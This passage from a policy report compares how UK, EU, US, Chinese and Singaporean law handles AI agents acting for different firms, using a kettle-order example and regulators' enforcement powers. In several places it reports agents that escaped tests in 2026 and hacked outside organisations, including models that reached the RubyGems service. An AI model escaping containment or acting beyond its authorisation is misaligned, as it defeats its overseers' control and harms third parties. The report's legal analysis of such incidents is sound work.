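| Employer's recruitment agent | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | On the model's developer |
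| Personal agent for any task | Change with what the user asks for | On the model's developer |
| Agent that escapes from a test | Doubtful, as nobody has put it into use | Disputed, if the company has not released the model |

None of the programs in the kettle order falls in a high-risk category. The score rates a company, and the Act's entry on credit covers only scores of individuals. The developer of the model behind the sales agent must consider whether the model could cause large-scale harm, but a price that is 80p too high is not harm on that scale. Each firm could comply with every rule in the Act and the order would still go wrong.

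The Act covers correlated failure better. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". If one flaw in a model made the agents of a thousand shops fail on the same day, the model's developer arguably should have looked for that flaw. The Act is harder to apply to an error that passes between agents on different models, because no single developer's model accounts for the whole risk.

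The agents that broke out of tests in 2026 also raise the question of whether EU law covers models still in testing. The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel notes that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as placing something on the market, and sees no consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to a model still in testing. The Commission's reading seems fair for a model that the company later sells, but weaker for one that never leaves the laboratory, even if that model has broken into somebody else's computers.

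### American law, rule by rule

The United States has no general AI statute, so federal regulators rely mostly on broad older laws. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC applies it to protect small firms as well as consumers. The Act works best against a company that made a promise, such as that its agent would ask before spending money. In the kettle order, nobody made any promise about the score's accuracy.

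US banks have detailed federal guidance on managing the models they rely on, but it excludes agentic AI. A bank that deploys an agent must still operate safely and treat its customers lawfully, though that guidance doesn't cover how to test the agent. British banks get slightly more direction, because the Financial Conduct Authority expects them to show that they understand how autonomous a system is and can control it under stress. In Britain, the bank and its senior managers also remain responsible when another company supplied the AI.

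Payments show how a general law can fail to do what it was meant to do. Suppose an American lets an agent spend up to $40 from her bank account on a kettle, and it spends $400. Under federal rules, a bank generally has to refund a transfer that another person made without authority. If the agent counts as a person, the rules make an exception because she gave it access to the account. If it counts as a tool, as the appeals court held under the hacking laws in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, she arguably made the transfer herself. Either way, she probably bears the loss, although she authorised only $40. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the existing rules don't fit such conduct neatly, and that Warner's draft leaves open how to divide the loss among customers, sellers, platforms and the companies behind the agents.

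States have filled some gaps. California has laws on pricing tools and on defendants who blame an AI for harm, and since January 2026 it has also had SB 53, a statute on the most powerful models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident if it causes death or injury. The definition would often exclude an agent that copies a stranger's files without hurting anyone, and it would always exclude two agents that work as intended but agree on a bad price.

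### Fines of billions and a staff of thirty-six

British regulators have strong powers on paper. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law, without going to court. The ICO's maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. Running a financial service without the necessary licence can be a crime.

So far, however, they have mostly asked questions about agents. The ICO has made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. Neely notes that nobody has been found in breach. The ICO's earlier work on models took two years and led ten developers to change, or promise to change, how they handle personal data. An eleventh, xAI, is under formal investigation. Those results are useful, but two years is slow when a product like Muse can gain millions of users within weeks.

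No regulator had to approve Muse before it went on sale in Britain. Meta informed the CMA of its plans some weeks in advance. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta has also committed to a monitoring and reporting scheme so that the ICO can scrutinise the product as it develops. This voluntary cooperation may well produce information faster than a formal demand would, and the ICO can still use its legal powers. But it works only with companies that choose to cooperate, and not all do.

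The DRCF (2026) took this up in a letter to ministers on 16 November, writing that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore criticises the government because agents will soon claim benefits and file tax returns for people, yet Loosemore knows of no senior official who has published a position on how public services should deal with them. The DRCF's four regulators can't fill that gap because public services are mostly outside their remit.

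The DRCF also has no power to break a deadlock between its four members, as Rijo (2026) points out in *DRCF*. A deadlock could arise, for example, because the FCA wants a bank to know which agent it is dealing with and what the customer has allowed, while the ICO wants firms to collect no more personal data than they need. A bank that logs a customer's full instructions to an agent may satisfy the FCA but collect more data than the ICO allows. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes agents as triggering duties under data protection, competition, financial and online safety law at once, which exposes gaps that sector-based rules were not designed to cover.

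In the EU, powers over developers of general-purpose models came into force on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, request access to a model and evaluate it, and companies that don't comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn from the European market or recalled.

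The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers began. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes five people two months. The unit could then complete

36 × 12 ÷ (5 × 2) ≈ 43

a year, if its staff did nothing else and took no holidays. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, so each could expect roughly one evaluation a year, while the leading companies release new models every few months. The unit can concentrate on the riskiest models and hire outside testers, which makes the position less bleak than the sum. But these 36 people evaluate models. Checking how firms use agents is mainly a job for national authorities, and the high-risk duties they would enforce don't begin until December 2027.

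The first cases are under way. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Soares, the Commission had already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report an incident in May in which its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The reporting duty already existed in May, but the power to fine a company for ignoring it began only in August. The failure to report is therefore a poor test of whether the powers work, but it does show the risk of relying on companies to report themselves.

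A spokesperson for the Commission said in September that the EU has "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees about the legal powers but wants more political backing, money and technical expertise for the AI Office. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin objects that a company can answer a restriction by announcing that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. He would prefer that regulators require specific precautions, such as no internet access until a safety problem is solved. The Act lets regulators require mitigation, so his proposal would use existing powers more precisely.

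The FTC has also started a consumer-protection investigation. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Unlike a voluntary scheme, a subpoena compels a company to answer. But the FTC's penalties are weaker than Europe's, because it can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. A first unfair or deceptive practice typically leads to an order about future conduct.

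### China and Singapore write rules for agents

Two Asian governments have addressed agents directly. China's Implementation Opinions on agents, dated 8 May 2026, define agents as a subject of policy and distinguish levels of decision-making authority. A rule that sorts decisions by who may make them suits the thirty-step recruitment agent better than Article 14 of the AI Act, which doesn't specify whether people must oversee each step or only the result.

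Chinese ministries use "opinions" to set policy and direct officials. Under Article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules may create administrative penalties, so a company can't be fined for breaching the Opinions alone, whether they take effect in July 2026 or later. To punish a company, officials have to use another law, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Chinese companies may well follow the Opinions anyway, because the same ministries grant approvals and write the binding rules that could come next.

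Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that firms limit in advance what an agent can do and access, keep named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly. The framework is voluntary, and if an agent causes a loss, Singapore's courts apply ordinary law, as they did to the two trading programs in *Quoine*.

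Britain also has a scheme of autonomy levels. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a March 2026 discussion paper from the DRCF's four regulators, describes agentic systems as ones that plan and act for users and can interact with people or other agents. The law firm Ashurst lists the paper's five levels as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The last two are largely theoretical. No British law attaches different duties to different levels.

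China and Britain therefore differ less than the phrase "new category" implies. China defines agents but punishes misconduct under its general laws, and Britain also applies its general laws while defining agents in a discussion paper. A definition helps firms and officials talk about the same thing, and deployers can use levels of authority to decide when to bring in a person. But a level describes what one agent may do for its own user. For example, if the purchasing agent may accept any price under £24 and the sales agent may raise its price for bad risks, the retailer can overpay even though both agents stay within their authority.

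### Agents of different firms under each regime

| Regime | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| UK | A firm's treatment of consumers and personal data; a bank's readiness for customers' agents | Ordinary business losses; an agent that doesn't reveal itself |
| EU | Risks from the most powerful models; listed uses, from December 2027 | Low-risk agents that do harm in combination; possibly unreleased models |
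| US | Deceptive or unfair conduct by a company; some state duties on developers | An authorised agent that oversteps; methods for testing banks' agents |
| China | Conduct that its general laws already punish | Harm from two agents that each stay within their authority |
| Singapore | Preparation by firms that follow the framework | Firms that ignore it; anything a firm can't see on the other side |

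Competition law adds some coverage to several of these rows because it can deal with agents that exchange prices. It mostly can't deal with two agents that learn to keep prices high without messaging each other.

According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the British regulators warn that interactions between several agents may make responsibility harder to establish. They suggest, among other things, that companies release new capabilities in stages so that someone can monitor the effects in real time. A company can do this for its own agent, but neither the retailer nor the supplier can stage the release of a combination that arose when one agent found the other on the web.

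In most rows, the law imposes no duty toward the other side of the exchange. The retailer's agent does not have to name its principal to the sales agent. The supplier does not have to pass on the order's number when it asks for a credit score, or tell the retailer that it asked. The scoring service does not have to explain its score to a company it has mistaken for another. A legislature could impose any of these duties on firms that send software to deal with other firms' software, without defining an agent. It would have to decide how much commercial secrecy to override, and whether the cost is justified for an order of kettles as well as for a loan.

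The gap is wider when the firms are in different countries. Suppose the retailer is in Leeds, the supplier in Hamburg and the scoring service in Ohio. The ICO could investigate if a person's data were involved, but the retailer is a company. A German authority could look at the supplier's agent, but the agent's use is not high-risk. The FTC could ask whether the scoring service had deceived anyone, and find that it had answered honestly about company 417. The investigator who solved the case needed six log entries from three firms, and none of these authorities has an obvious reason to ask for more than two of them.
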